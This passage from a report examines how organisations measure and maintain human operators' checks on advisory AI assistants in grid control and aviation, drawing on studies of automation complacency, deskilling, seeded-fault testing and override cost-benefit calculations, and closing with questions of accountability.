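One fault can put operators on guard for the next, and an organisation can reduce this effect by reporting each operator's first fault separately. The later faults are still useful for comparing screens or procedures, provided that every version contains equally difficult faults. For the safety case, the organisation should use the first-fault result with its full margin of uncertainty. If all 30 operators tested caught their first fault, it could claim a catch rate of at least 90% for faults of that kind and difficulty. It could not claim 100%, or assume the same rate for missing advice, which needs separate trials.

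## Calculating how much the operator's check adds

How much an operator's check adds depends on how many errors the assistant makes, as well as on the operator's catch rate. Operators who catch 90% of wrong advice stop 900 errors if the assistant makes 1,000 but only nine if it makes ten. They may also cause errors by refusing good advice. One way to calculate their contribution is to measure how far they, rather than the machine, determine what happens. Another is to subtract the errors their check adds from those it prevents.

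### The human share in an outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, developed a formula for how much a person determines an outcome. They call the result "causal responsibility". "Human share" is a less misleading name, because the figure doesn't establish who is accountable for the outcome.

The model treats the person and the machine as two detectors of a condition, such as a fire or an overload. Each gets a reading that tends to be higher when the condition is present, but the readings with and without it overlap. Detection sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two average readings, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, a detector can only guess. With a neutral threshold, a detector with a d′ of 1 is right in 69% of cases, and one with a d′ of 2.3 is right in 87%.

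The formula also uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. If Y is the machine's advice and X is the person's action, then:

human share = H(X | Y) ÷ H(X)

H(X) is an outsider's uncertainty about what the person will do, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the outsider knows the advice. The share of uncertainty that remains is 0% if the person always follows the advice and 100% if the person ignores it, because knowing the advice then doesn't help the outsider predict what the person will do.

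Douer and Meyer's example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves a person to decide whether to fire. The arithmetic is the same for any yes-or-no warning. One object in five is a target, and missing a target costs one and a half times as much as firing at something else. Suppose the automation has a d′ of 2 and the person a d′ of 1, and that the person knows how reliable the automation is and combines the two sources of evidence perfectly. For 1,000 objects, the model gives these results:

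| The automation's answer | Objects | Person agrees | Person overrules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 193 | 178 | 15 |
| Not a target | 807 | 800 | 7 |

An outsider's uncertainty about the person's action is 0.691 bits without the automation's answer and 0.135 bits with it, so the human share, the ratio of the second figure to the first, is 19.5%. The person overrules the automation in 22 cases, correcting an error in about 14 of them and creating one in the other eight. Even a perfectly rational person therefore removes a net total of only about six of the automation's roughly 115 errors.

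The share is low because the person needs strong evidence to overrule a good detector. The chance that a target is present is 72% when the automation reports one and about 8% when it reports none. As the automation improves, these figures approach 100% and 0%, and the person's own reading is less often strong enough to outweigh them. Douer and Meyer prove that the share falls steadily as the automation's d′ rises. In their example, it drops below 20% when the automation is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is close to zero when the automation is more than three times as sensitive.

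The share also depends on whether the designer and the operator weigh misses against false alarms in the same way. If they differ widely, they will set different thresholds. An assistant that warns too readily, for example, leaves the operator to sort the real warnings from the false ones. Douer and Meyer found that when the automation was three times as sensitive as the person, a more than tenfold difference in thresholds raised the share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%.

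### Measured and felt contributions

The model describes what an ideal person would do. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared it with the behaviour of 60 students playing factory quality inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer. A red or green square showed an automatic system's verdict, and the student then accepted or rejected the item.

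The researchers set the students' d′ at 1 or 2.3 by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. Every student judged 100 items with a poor system and 100 with a good one. The first 50 of each served mainly as practice.

| Student's d′ | System's d′ | Predicted human share | Measured human share | d′ achieved together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.0 |
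| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 2.6 |

Students with poor evidence and a good system contributed almost four times as much as they should have, because they overestimated their own ability. Student and system together had a d′ of 2.0, while the system alone had 2.3, so these students would have done better to copy the coloured square. When student and system were equally good, the pair did better than either could alone. No group worked without a system, so the students' own d′ is what a perfect observer could have got from the rectangles.

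In a second experiment, 30 other students worked with the same combination of poor evidence and a good system, and the human share was 43%. They also used an equally sensitive system with a much lower threshold. It flagged almost every defective item, but about half of its red signals were false. For this system, the model predicted a human share of 73%, and the actual share was 85%.

The students also rated their own contribution. Across the six conditions in the two experiments, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares. However, the students' opinion of the system influenced their ratings more than their measured contribution did. If an organisation asks operators how much they contribute, their answers may therefore mainly reflect what they think of the tool.

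### A share of zero in a real control room

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the formula to an Israeli dairy. When a sensor reports that one of 30 milk containers is empty, the operator presses a button to wash it with detergent. About once a month, a short circuit makes a sensor report that a full container is empty, and the wash ruins the milk. Even so, 99.975% of the alerts are correct.

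An operator who doubts an alert can walk to the container, climb a ladder and look inside. If the alert was correct, the 15-minute delay costs 750 shekels. Washing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. The operators estimated that about 90% of the time they could tell from memory whether a container was full.

With these figures, an alert is correct 99.8% of the time even when the operator believes the container is full. In that case, going to look costs 748 shekels on average, while obeying the alert costs 11. The best policy is always to obey, so the operator's share is zero.

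That result depends heavily on the 90% figure, which mixes vague memories with certain ones. Climbing the ladder to look is worthwhile if the chance of a false alert is above about 13%. To reach that level, the operator needs evidence that is about 600 times as likely when the container is full as when it is empty. A memory that is right 90% of the time is only nine times as likely when the container is full. But in one scenario that the researchers described to the dairy's staff, the shift manager had filled the container half an hour before the alert, and a full container lasts four hours on average. An operator who knew that would have been right to climb the ladder. The dairy could give its operators a useful check by showing the time of the last filling beside each alert.

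### What the share leaves out

The human share measures the operator's influence, whether or not that influence improves the result, so a high share doesn't prove that the operator's check works. Someone who ignored the assistant and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%. The students with poor evidence and a good system had a larger share than was optimal under the model, and did worse because of it.

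The share also doesn't reflect how serious each error is. The model uses the severity of errors only to set how much evidence a rational person needs before overruling the machine. After that, the formula weights every decision equally, so rejecting advice that would have blacked out a city counts the same as rejecting advice that would have caused a ten-minute delay.

The calculation can also miss conditions outside the operating domain. Douer and Meyer assume that the system's behaviour is stable and that the person knows how reliable it is. If damaged sensors reduce the automation's d′ to almost nothing, the human's share rises to nearly 100%, but the formula shows this only if someone applies it to those conditions separately. If the share is 10% in 9,999 hours and 100% in one, the average over all 10,000 hours is about 10.01%.

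The model also assumes that the operator's evidence is independent of the assistant's. That assumption fails when the operator reads the same sensor as the assistant, so the model would overestimate what the operator can add.

### Errors prevented and errors added

To find out whether the check does more good than harm, the organisation has to count the errors the check causes. Suppose the operators in the invented control room reject 1% of correct advice. They usually choose another plan that works, but in 20% of these cases they choose one that doesn't. Suppose also that whenever they catch wrong advice, they replace it with a correct action.

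With 100 wrong recommendations a year, the check prevents 70 errors. The operators also reject 99 of the 9,900 correct recommendations and choose badly in about 20 of those cases. The table shows how these numbers change as the assistant improves.

| In one year | 100 wrong | 28 wrong | 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the check prevents | 70 | 20 | 7 |
| Errors the check adds | 20 | 20 | 20 |
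| Total errors with the check | 50 | 28 | 23 |
| Total errors if operators follow everything | 100 | 28 | 10 |

The operator's check halves errors when the assistant makes 100 a year, but more than doubles them when it makes ten. When the assistant is wrong less often, the operator has fewer errors to catch but still rejects about as much correct advice, because the amount of correct advice hardly changes.

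Let e be the assistant's error rate, c the catch rate, f the share of correct advice that operators reject, and b the share of those rejections that end badly. Let k be the cost of a caught error divided by the cost of an added one. The check breaks even when:

k × c × e = f × b × (1 − e)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, k is 1 and the equation becomes 0.7e = 0.002(1 − e). The break-even error rate is then about 0.285%, or 1 in 350. If the assistant is wrong less often than that, the check does more harm than good on average.

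Reducing false rejections helps more than raising the catch rate. If operators caught every error, the break-even rate would fall only to about 1 in 500. If they rejected 0.1% of correct advice instead of 1%, it would fall to about 1 in 3,500. With ten errors a year, the operators reject about 107 recommendations, only seven of which are wrong, so about one rejection in 15 is justified.

The company could therefore ask operators to confirm each rejection with a separate load-flow calculation when time allows. Suppose this reduced false rejections to 0.1% but lowered the catch rate to 63%, because operators sometimes dropped correct objections. With ten errors a year, the check would prevent about six errors and add two, so it would be useful again.

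As with seeded faults, an organisation needs large tests to measure the rates in this calculation. Ruling out a false-rejection rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 correct recommendations with no rejections. The table also assumes that operators still catch 70% of errors as errors become rarer, which is probably optimistic.

It would be hard to tell from the human share that the check had become harmful. If half the recommendations were to switch something and half were to leave the grid alone, the human share would be about 12% with 100 errors a year and 9% with ten. The check would prevent a net 50 errors in the first case and add a net 13 in the second.

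### When one error costs more than another

The break-even rate is much lower if the errors operators catch are more harmful than the ones they add. If a caught error is 100 times as harmful, the rate falls from 1 in 350 to about 1 in 35,000, or one wrong recommendation every three and a half years. With ten wrong recommendations a year, the check is worthwhile if a caught error is at least about three times as harmful as an added one.

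There is some reason to expect such a difference. Advice that would overload a major line may look odd to an experienced operator, while the operator's own alternative is often a familiar plan that is only inefficient. But operators can also reject an urgent and correct warning. If an added error does ten times as much harm as a caught one would have done, the break-even rate rises to about 1 in 36, and the check would do more harm than good even with 100 errors a year.

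A single ratio for a whole control room would therefore be misleading. The grid company could calculate the break-even rate separately for routine advice that is easy to reverse, advice that could cause a blackout, and urgent warnings. It might then ask operators to accept routine advice unless they had clear evidence against it, and use the time saved to check advice that could cause a blackout.

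### People and AI compared with either alone

Some people argue that human intervention becomes redundant or harmful because it can add delay and new mistakes to a result that was already right. Considerable experimental evidence supports this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses occurred mainly in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

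These results fit Douer and Meyer's experiment, where students with poor evidence lowered the performance of a good system. A check can still help when the person has information that the AI lacks, as a grid operator may after a phone call from a field crew. An average over many tasks can hide such cases.

In Skitka's experiment with the simulated flights, a student who followed the aid blindly would have made 12 errors in 100 events, barely more than the average of 11.33 among the students who used it. On average, those students prevented 5.64 of the aid's errors and added 4.97 of their own. If they had kept preventing and adding errors at the same rates, they would have added more than they prevented whenever the aid failed in fewer than about 11% of events. This is a rough estimate, because some of the added errors may have been slips rather than deliberate refusals to follow the aid.

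*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* provides newer evidence for this. In its experiment, participants without explanations overrode 40% of wrong advice and about 30% of correct advice. If every override of wrong advice fixed an error and every override of correct advice caused one, overriding would have reduced errors overall only if the AI was wrong more than 43% of the time. With explanations, that threshold would have been about 40%. Trained operators with separate instruments should do better, but an organisation has to test whether they do.

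For an advisory-only assistant, "AI alone" means an operator who carries out every recommendation. Evidence that this would produce fewer errors is a reason to change how operators treat advice, but it doesn't show that the organisation could remove the operators, who also notice missing advice, talk to other people and take over when the tool fails.

### The reply from rare events and Qantas flight 32

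Defenders of the human check reply that averages leave out the events that matter most. In unusual conditions, automation can repeatedly give wrong advice, and an operator who rejects it may prevent a disaster that would do more harm than years of small errors.

The standard example is Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 that left Singapore for Sydney in 2010 with 469 people on board. *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how an engine exploded and debris damaged the fuel tanks and cut hundreds of network cables. With many sensor readings meaningless, the automation gave advice that made no sense or was dangerous, such as transferring fuel from undamaged tanks to damaged ones. The crew ignored it and landed safely.

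Some details in the accident report affect how far the case applies elsewhere. According to *In-flight uncontained engine failure* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2013), five pilots were in the cockpit because two extra captains were on board for a routine check. The crew needed about 50 minutes to work through the messages, and one pilot went into the cabin to look at the damage and saw fuel leaking from the left wing.

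The crew therefore had time, extra people and evidence that did not come from the automation. A pilot flying alone with one minute to act would have none of these. The case shows that advice can become dangerous when damage takes an aircraft outside the conditions its designers expected, and that people can recognise this. It doesn't show how often a modern AI assistant would fail in the same way, because the automation was a set of fixed procedures that relied on working sensors.

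One case is enough to refute the claim that human judgement can never add anything to good automation, but whether the check does more good than harm depends on how often such events happen. Suppose the invented control room's assistant makes ten errors a year, so that the check adds a net 13 errors a year. If operators prevent a disaster once every 20 years, the check does more good than harm as long as the disaster is worse than 260 ordinary errors, as a regional blackout might well be. If they prevent one every 2,000 years, the disaster has to be worse than 26,000 ordinary errors.

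We can't tell which of these possibilities is right from a single event. If an event happens once in a given period, the 95% confidence interval for its average rate runs from one in 40 periods to more than five per period, a range of about 220-fold. This interval also assumes that someone chose the period before knowing what would happen, whereas people cite flight 32 because it ended so well.

In other famous cases, overruling automation did harm. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, a collision-avoidance device told the crew of a Tupolev airliner to climb, while the air traffic controller told them to descend. The crew descended and the airliner hit a cargo plane, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. Any estimate of how much overruling automation helps has to include Überlingen as well as successes like flight 32.

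The outcome also does not reliably show whether a refusal was sensible. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, accept that their average share cannot be calculated for a single event. They instead propose measuring how much of the information behind the decision came from the person and how reasonable the action was given everything the person knew.

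In an example from Douer and Meyer, an alarm reports a problem, but the person has strong evidence against it. The alarm and the evidence together imply an 8% chance that the problem is real. The person rejects the alarm and turns out to be wrong. Douer and Meyer attribute 79% of the information to the person and rate the decision as entirely reasonable. By the same standard, the flight 32 crew were sensible to refuse to transfer fuel because they had good reason to think the tanks were damaged, and their decision would have been just as sensible if the aircraft had crashed for another reason.

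Flight 32 supports keeping the operator's power to refuse advice and keeping instruments that work without the assistant. It supports second-guessing every recommendation in normal conditions much less. An organisation could ask operators to follow routine advice unless they have strong independent evidence against it, and to stop relying on the assistant once they know its sensors are damaged or conditions are outside its operating domain.

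To estimate how much the check adds in emergencies, the organisation would need every recorded case in which crews faced doubtful automated advice, including those where they followed it and those where refusing it made things worse. It could add simulated emergencies, some with correct advice and some with wrong advice. Together, these cases would give a catch rate and a false-rejection rate for the conditions in which the rare-event argument applies, though the estimate would still depend on how often real emergencies occur.

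Regulators sometimes have to decide without such figures. In June 2025, EASA considered whether one pilot could fly the cruise phase while the other rested. According to Communications of the ACM, the agency concluded that nobody could yet sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots on duty, citing fatigue, incapacitation and the difficulty of checking on a startled pilot. EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to reduce the crew, so defenders of the second pilot did not have to show how often a case like flight 32 would occur.

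## Keeping the check effective as errors become rare

The calculations so far assumed that operators would keep catching 70% of wrong advice however rare it became. Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why they probably won't. She was writing mainly about process plants in which a person watches an automatic controller and takes over when it fails. The better the controller works, the less practice that person gets. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

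An advisory-only assistant leaves the operator with more to do than automation that acts on its own, because the operator still has to carry out every action. But Bainbridge warned that people react more slowly when following a computer's advice than when they work out the actions themselves, and that they get no practice in being "intelligent".

A reliable assistant can weaken the operator's check in three ways: operators turn their attention to other work, they miss errors because errors are rare, and they lose skills they no longer use. An organisation has to look for each separately, because the remedies differ.

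### Attention moves to other work

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and the researchers recorded whether they noticed the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability participants were detecting substantially fewer of the routine's failures than the others.

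The researchers called this complacency, but competing work seems to explain it better than laziness. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. They could evidently see the failures but looked for them less when they had other work, as operators in control rooms and cockpits nearly always do.

This experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, so it doesn't show that people check a better tool less carefully. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* gives more direct evidence. Participants looked for target letters in images on which a simulated AI model had drawn boxes. As the model became more accurate, they did better overall but more often accepted a box around the wrong letter. The researchers concluded that people had stopped looking carefully at what the boxes contained.

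Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that organisations rotate the people who oversee AI and train them to recognise fatigue. Their position paper is about AI agents that act, and it does not test rotation with advisory tools. An operator who has just rotated in may be fresh but know too little about the state of the grid to judge the advice, unless they have had time to catch up. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

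### People miss what they rarely see

An operator who looks at every recommendation can still miss the errors. People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing prevalence alone has raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more across many tasks. Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

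People may miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner or demand stronger evidence before reporting one. They may also miss them because they get into the habit of pressing the same button, as an operator might with "accept".

If the assistant in the invented control room makes ten errors a year, one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong. Its errors are then rarer than cancers in breast screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America.

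However, judging advice differs from searching an image. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people classified items one at a time without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people included more doubtful items in it. An operator who reacted that way would reject more good advice. When people did get feedback, they missed more of the rare items instead. We therefore can't tell from the laboratory evidence whether operators in a particular control room will reject more good advice or miss more errors. The evidence also suggests that telling operators they were right after every acceptance is risky, because hundreds of confirmations may teach them to expect no errors.

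### Unused skills fade

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. With the autopilot off, they still scanned the instruments and handled the controls fairly well, although their speed control slipped during the busy climb after an abandoned landing.

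They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them. When they navigated without the flight management computer, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to break off the approach, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant navigation error.

The researchers also switched off the system that announces instrument failures and made the pilot's altimeter give false readings, while other altimeters in the cockpit stayed correct. Every pilot said aloud that something was wrong, but the researchers saw only 11 check another altimeter, and 12 followed the faulty one until they had left their assigned altitude. An operator can notice a problem and still act on the wrong information.

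The study did not compare these 16 pilots with pilots of less automated aircraft or with their own earlier performance, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors, but that is a correlation among 16 people.

Its division between hand skills and thinking skills matters for advisory tools. The operator still moves the switches or flies the aircraft, and so practises the skills that last longest, while the assistant takes over finding the fault and working out a remedy. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, describe how grid engineers now look for solutions by hand, drawing on experience, and verify them in simulations. If an assistant proposed the solutions, the engineers would do less of this work but would still need the same knowledge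 to recognise a bad proposal.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence, from colonoscopies that doctors in four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced an AI detection tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain some of the drop, and finding growths on a video image is a different job from planning a diversion. The result still justifies measuring how operators perform without the tool.

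Operators may also pick up the assistant's mistakes. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples with the help of an AI that was consistently wrong about one kind. They misclassified 35% of those samples, compared with 4% for people working unaided. In a later phase, which tested whether they had acquired the AI's bias, they still misclassified 24%. Participants warned that the AI could err did little better at first, at 32%, but improved to 15% in the later phase. A warning therefore seems worth giving, though the warned group still made more errors than the unaided group, which misclassified 6%.

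### A worse overseer and a safer system

Suppose the developer cuts the assistant's errors in the hypothetical control room from 100 a year to 10, while the share that operators catch falls from 70% to 40%.

| In one year | Earlier assistant | Improved assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 40% |
| Wrong, and the operator declines | 70 | 4 |
| Wrong, and the operator follows | 30 | 6 |

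The operators have become much worse at catching errors, but they follow only a fifth as many wrong recommendations. Even if they caught none, they would follow ten instead of 30. On these numbers, it would be a mistake to reject the improved assistant because it makes operators less attentive.

The improved assistant is safer unless the six errors operators still follow each year are, on average, more than five times as severe as the 30 they followed before. That could easily happen, because developers tend to fix errors that are frequent and easy to reproduce, which leaves those that arise in rare conditions, such as the loss of two major lines at once. If each of the original 30 errors cost €10,000, the yearly total was €300,000. If five of the remaining six cost the same and the sixth causes a blackout costing €1 million, the total is €1.05 million.

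The organisation can't wait for such an error to appear in the records. It has to assess how severe the assistant's possible errors are, for example by simulating what would happen if an operator followed each wrong recommendation found in testing.

Restoring the catch rate to 70% would prevent three more errors a year. Whether that justifies the cost of a maintenance programme also depends on how severe the errors are and on the days when the shift has to work without the assistant. The table does not include those days, but a falling catch rate can be an early sign that operators are no longer ready for them.

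### Seeded faults in recurrent training

Ordinary records would barely show the fall in the catch rate. The number of justified refusals drops from 70 a year to four, but it would have dropped to about seven even if the operators had kept catching the same share of errors. When the expected number is seven, four or fewer will occur by chance in about 17% of years.

Seeded faults, the deliberate errors used to test the tool before it entered service, avoid this problem because the testers control how many there are. The organisation can include them in operators' existing simulator sessions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 40%, it needs a little over 40 independent faults in each of the two tests it compares. A small control room may have to pool its results with those of other companies that use the same tool, screens and procedures.

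Airports go further and test screeners during live work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. When the screener detects it, the system immediately identifies it as a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

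A grid company or airline shouldn't copy this by planting errors in live advice. A fake gun added to an X-ray image can't hurt anyone if the screener misses it, but an operator who misses a planted switching error may carry it out. Bainbridge adds that operators will stop trusting a computer if an organisation artificially makes it fail more often.

Seeded faults might also make operators better at noticing real ones. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of ordinary displays. In one version, they scattered 50 extra displays containing a T among 250 ordinary ones and revealed the answer after each extra display. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed very rare. The improvement seems to have come from the students believing that Ts were more common, rather than from the feedback alone.

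Three details make this less promising for a control room. The extra displays raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%, far above any realistic error rate. They also appeared in the same session as the real ones, whereas an operator may go months between simulator sessions. And when students had to look for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. Operators who practise on overloaded lines may therefore get better at spotting overloads but not at spotting old data.

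Earlier attempts have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes one team's tests of seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. An organisation should therefore use seeded faults mainly to measure the catch rate, and should not count on a lasting improvement until it has demonstrated one.

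As in the initial tests, frequent faults can inflate the measured catch rate. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* gives the same caution about test sets with unusually many cancers. Operators in a training session also know they are being watched, which can inflate the rate too. The trend across sessions is more reliable than the rate itself, as long as testers keep the difficulty constant and replace faults that operators have heard about from colleagues.

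### Practice without the tool

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impossible, having them practise in a simulator. With an advisory tool, an operator could choose one real congestion problem per shift, work out a remedy with the assistant's screen closed, and then compare it with the assistant's. This takes perhaps 20 minutes and maintains the operator's skill at finding solutions. Pilots could do the same in cruise by choosing a diversion airport before asking the assistant for a recommendation.

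Operators should check their own remedy against an independent calculation as well as against the assistant's. Otherwise, operators who disagree with the assistant may conclude that they were wrong and learn its errors, as the participants in the classification experiment did.

Practice has to cover varied failures. In Casner and colleagues' experiment, pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training handled the three failures no better than other pilots. The researchers suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge similarly argues that trainers can't simulate faults nobody has foreseen, so they should teach general strategies for solving problems.

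A good average result in exercises can hide a problem among new staff. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. If six operators learned the job before the assistant arrived and two learned it afterwards, the average for all eight will look good for years. The organisation should report the two groups separately and have new operators learn to solve problems by hand before they use the assistant. It should also hold some exercises without notice and at busy times, because performance in a planned exercise on a quiet afternoon is weak evidence of how operators would handle an outage at the evening peak.

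### Records of acceptances and overrides

The acceptance rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because it is high both when operators rightly trust a good assistant and when they have stopped paying attention. If ten of 10,000 recommendations were wrong, operators who judged every one correctly would accept 99.90%. Operators who caught 40% of the errors and never refused good advice would accept 99.96%, and operators who accepted everything without reading it would accept 100%. A dashboard that rounds to the nearest per cent would show 100% for all three groups.

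The time operators take to accept advice is also an ambiguous sign of how carefully they check it. An experienced operator may recognise a familiar plan in five seconds, and someone who leaves the recommendation open for two minutes may be on the telephone. But if operators accept advice faster than anyone could read it, they can't be checking it.

The organisation therefore needs to find out later whether each override was right. Overrides are few enough that experts can review all of them. Nobody followed the rejected advice, so the reviewers have to simulate its effects. They should work from the information available at the time, without knowing how events turned out or which plan came from the assistant.

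Accepted errors are harder to find. If six of 9,996 accepted recommendations are wrong, a random sample of 500 has only about a one in four chance of containing any of them. A better check is to run every accepted plan through an independent load-flow program overnight and have experts examine the ones it flags. This finds overloads, but it misses plans that were merely poor and any error that comes from data the program shares with the assistant.

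If managers question every override but no acceptances, operators will learn to accept the assistant's advice. Reviewers should therefore examine some acceptances in the same way, and ask operators to briefly record their reasons for both overrides and acceptances.

### Retesting after a model update

A new model can make fewer errors and still be harder to check, because it errs in different situations. Suppose operators know the assistant is unreliable when wind power changes quickly, so they examine its advice closely at those times. An update then fixes the wind problem but introduces rarer errors during maintenance outages, when the operators check the advice less closely.

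Before installing an update, the organisation should run the old and new models on the same archive of past situations. If they disagree in 300 of 10,000 cases, experts can examine those 300 first. They should also check a sample of cases where the models agree, because both may be wrong. The archive contains only conditions that have already occurred on the grid. If the developer trained the new model on the archive, the results will overstate its performance, so the organisation should withhold some cases from the developer.

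After a model update, the company has to test the operators again with seeded faults based on the new model's own errors, because the catch rate for the old model's errors may be a poor guide to the catch rate for the new ones. If a company needs more than 40 surprise faults for a useful test, it can't repeat that test every month, so it may have to limit updates to one or two a year. It should also avoid changing the screen or the procedure at the same time as the model, because it couldn't tell which change had affected the operators.

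If the supplier runs the model on its own computers, the contract should forbid changes to the model without notice, because operators see too few recommendations to detect an unannounced one.

### Deciding what to do with the results

Before it sees any results, the organisation should set the limits that trigger a decision. Otherwise it will be tempted to explain away a poor result for a tool that everyone likes.

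| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Operators had the evidence and time to catch the errors but did not use them, and improve with practice | Retrain |
| Operators lack independent evidence, find it too late or keep overlooking it after training | Redesign the display, procedure or timing |
| Serious misses occur mainly in certain conditions | Restrict the tool to other conditions |
| Serious errors remain likely and none of these measures controls them | Withdraw the tool |
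| The tool meets its safety requirements without the operator's check, and overrides do more harm than good | Consider seeking approval for a tool that acts |

Retraining is the cheapest response, so organisations are most likely to choose it by default. If a second round of seeded faults shows no improvement, they should stop blaming operators' poor vigilance and change the design. Restricting the tool takes effect sooner than retraining or redesign. A grid company could, for example, switch off recommendations during double outages on the day it discovers the problem.

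Withdrawing the assistant takes preparation. If the company has come to rely on it to run the grid closer to its limits, switching it off overnight could be more dangerous than leaving it on for a week while the company implements the fallback plan from its safety case.

A low catch rate shows that operators add little to the assistant's advice, but not that the assistant is safe enough to act alone. To judge that, the organisation needs the assistant's error rate at each level of severity, the harm caused by overrides in normal and unusual conditions, and evidence about missing advice. If these support automatic action, the organisation should apply for approval at EASA's Level 2A or higher, or the equivalent in its industry, and have the new connection to the equipment assessed. Until approval is granted, it should keep testing the operators, because only they can stop a wrong recommendation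 from being carried out.

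## Assigning accountability as the assistant improves

Some wrong recommendations will get through however well an organisation maintains the operator's check, and someone will have to answer for the results. According to the second disputed claim, the operator remains accountable because the operator still decides. But accountability takes several forms, which can fall on different people. A court may order compensation, which the employer usually pays because most legal systems hold employers liable for their employees' negligence at work. A prosecutor may also charge individuals, a regulator may suspend a licence, and an employer may dismiss someone, so an operator who pays no compensation may still lose their career.

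### Three views of who should answer

EASA comes closest to claiming that nothing changes, though it assumes this more than it argues for it. In its 2024 guidance, EASA gives the operator of a Level 1 tool full authority. On accountability, it covers auditability and risk management but says other parts of the subject fall outside its remit. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that regulators ask who remains responsible for a decision "in the case of advanced automation". It doesn't suggest asking this about tools that only assist, presumably because it considers the answer obvious.

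The draft of Issue 3 may be slightly less absolute about human responsibility. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the human is "still predominantly responsible" at Level 2B, though that phrase may be the blogger's own. If it reflects EASA's view, the operator's responsibility starts to shrink at Level 2B, but the blog reports no such change for a Level 1 tool.

In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* (December 2025), the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, accept that ultimate responsibility lies with pilots, controllers and maintenance staff. But the associations argue that as long as these people are accountable for the outcome, they must have a matching degree of control, understanding and authority.

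The associations therefore argue that an AI system should always offer a pilot options, never a single fixed outcome, and should show how it selected them and how confident it is. The pilot should decide which option to take, if any, and start every action. An assistant that recommends only one diversion airport would not meet these requirements, even if it has no connection to the aircraft.

ECA and IFALPA also worry that sharing decisions with an AI system would encourage people to protect themselves from liability rather than make the best decision. A pilot might doubt a recommended airport but accept it because the record would then show that the system had chosen it. An organisation can protect itself in a similar way by making operators tick a box that reads "I have verified this advice", whether or not they had time to verify it.

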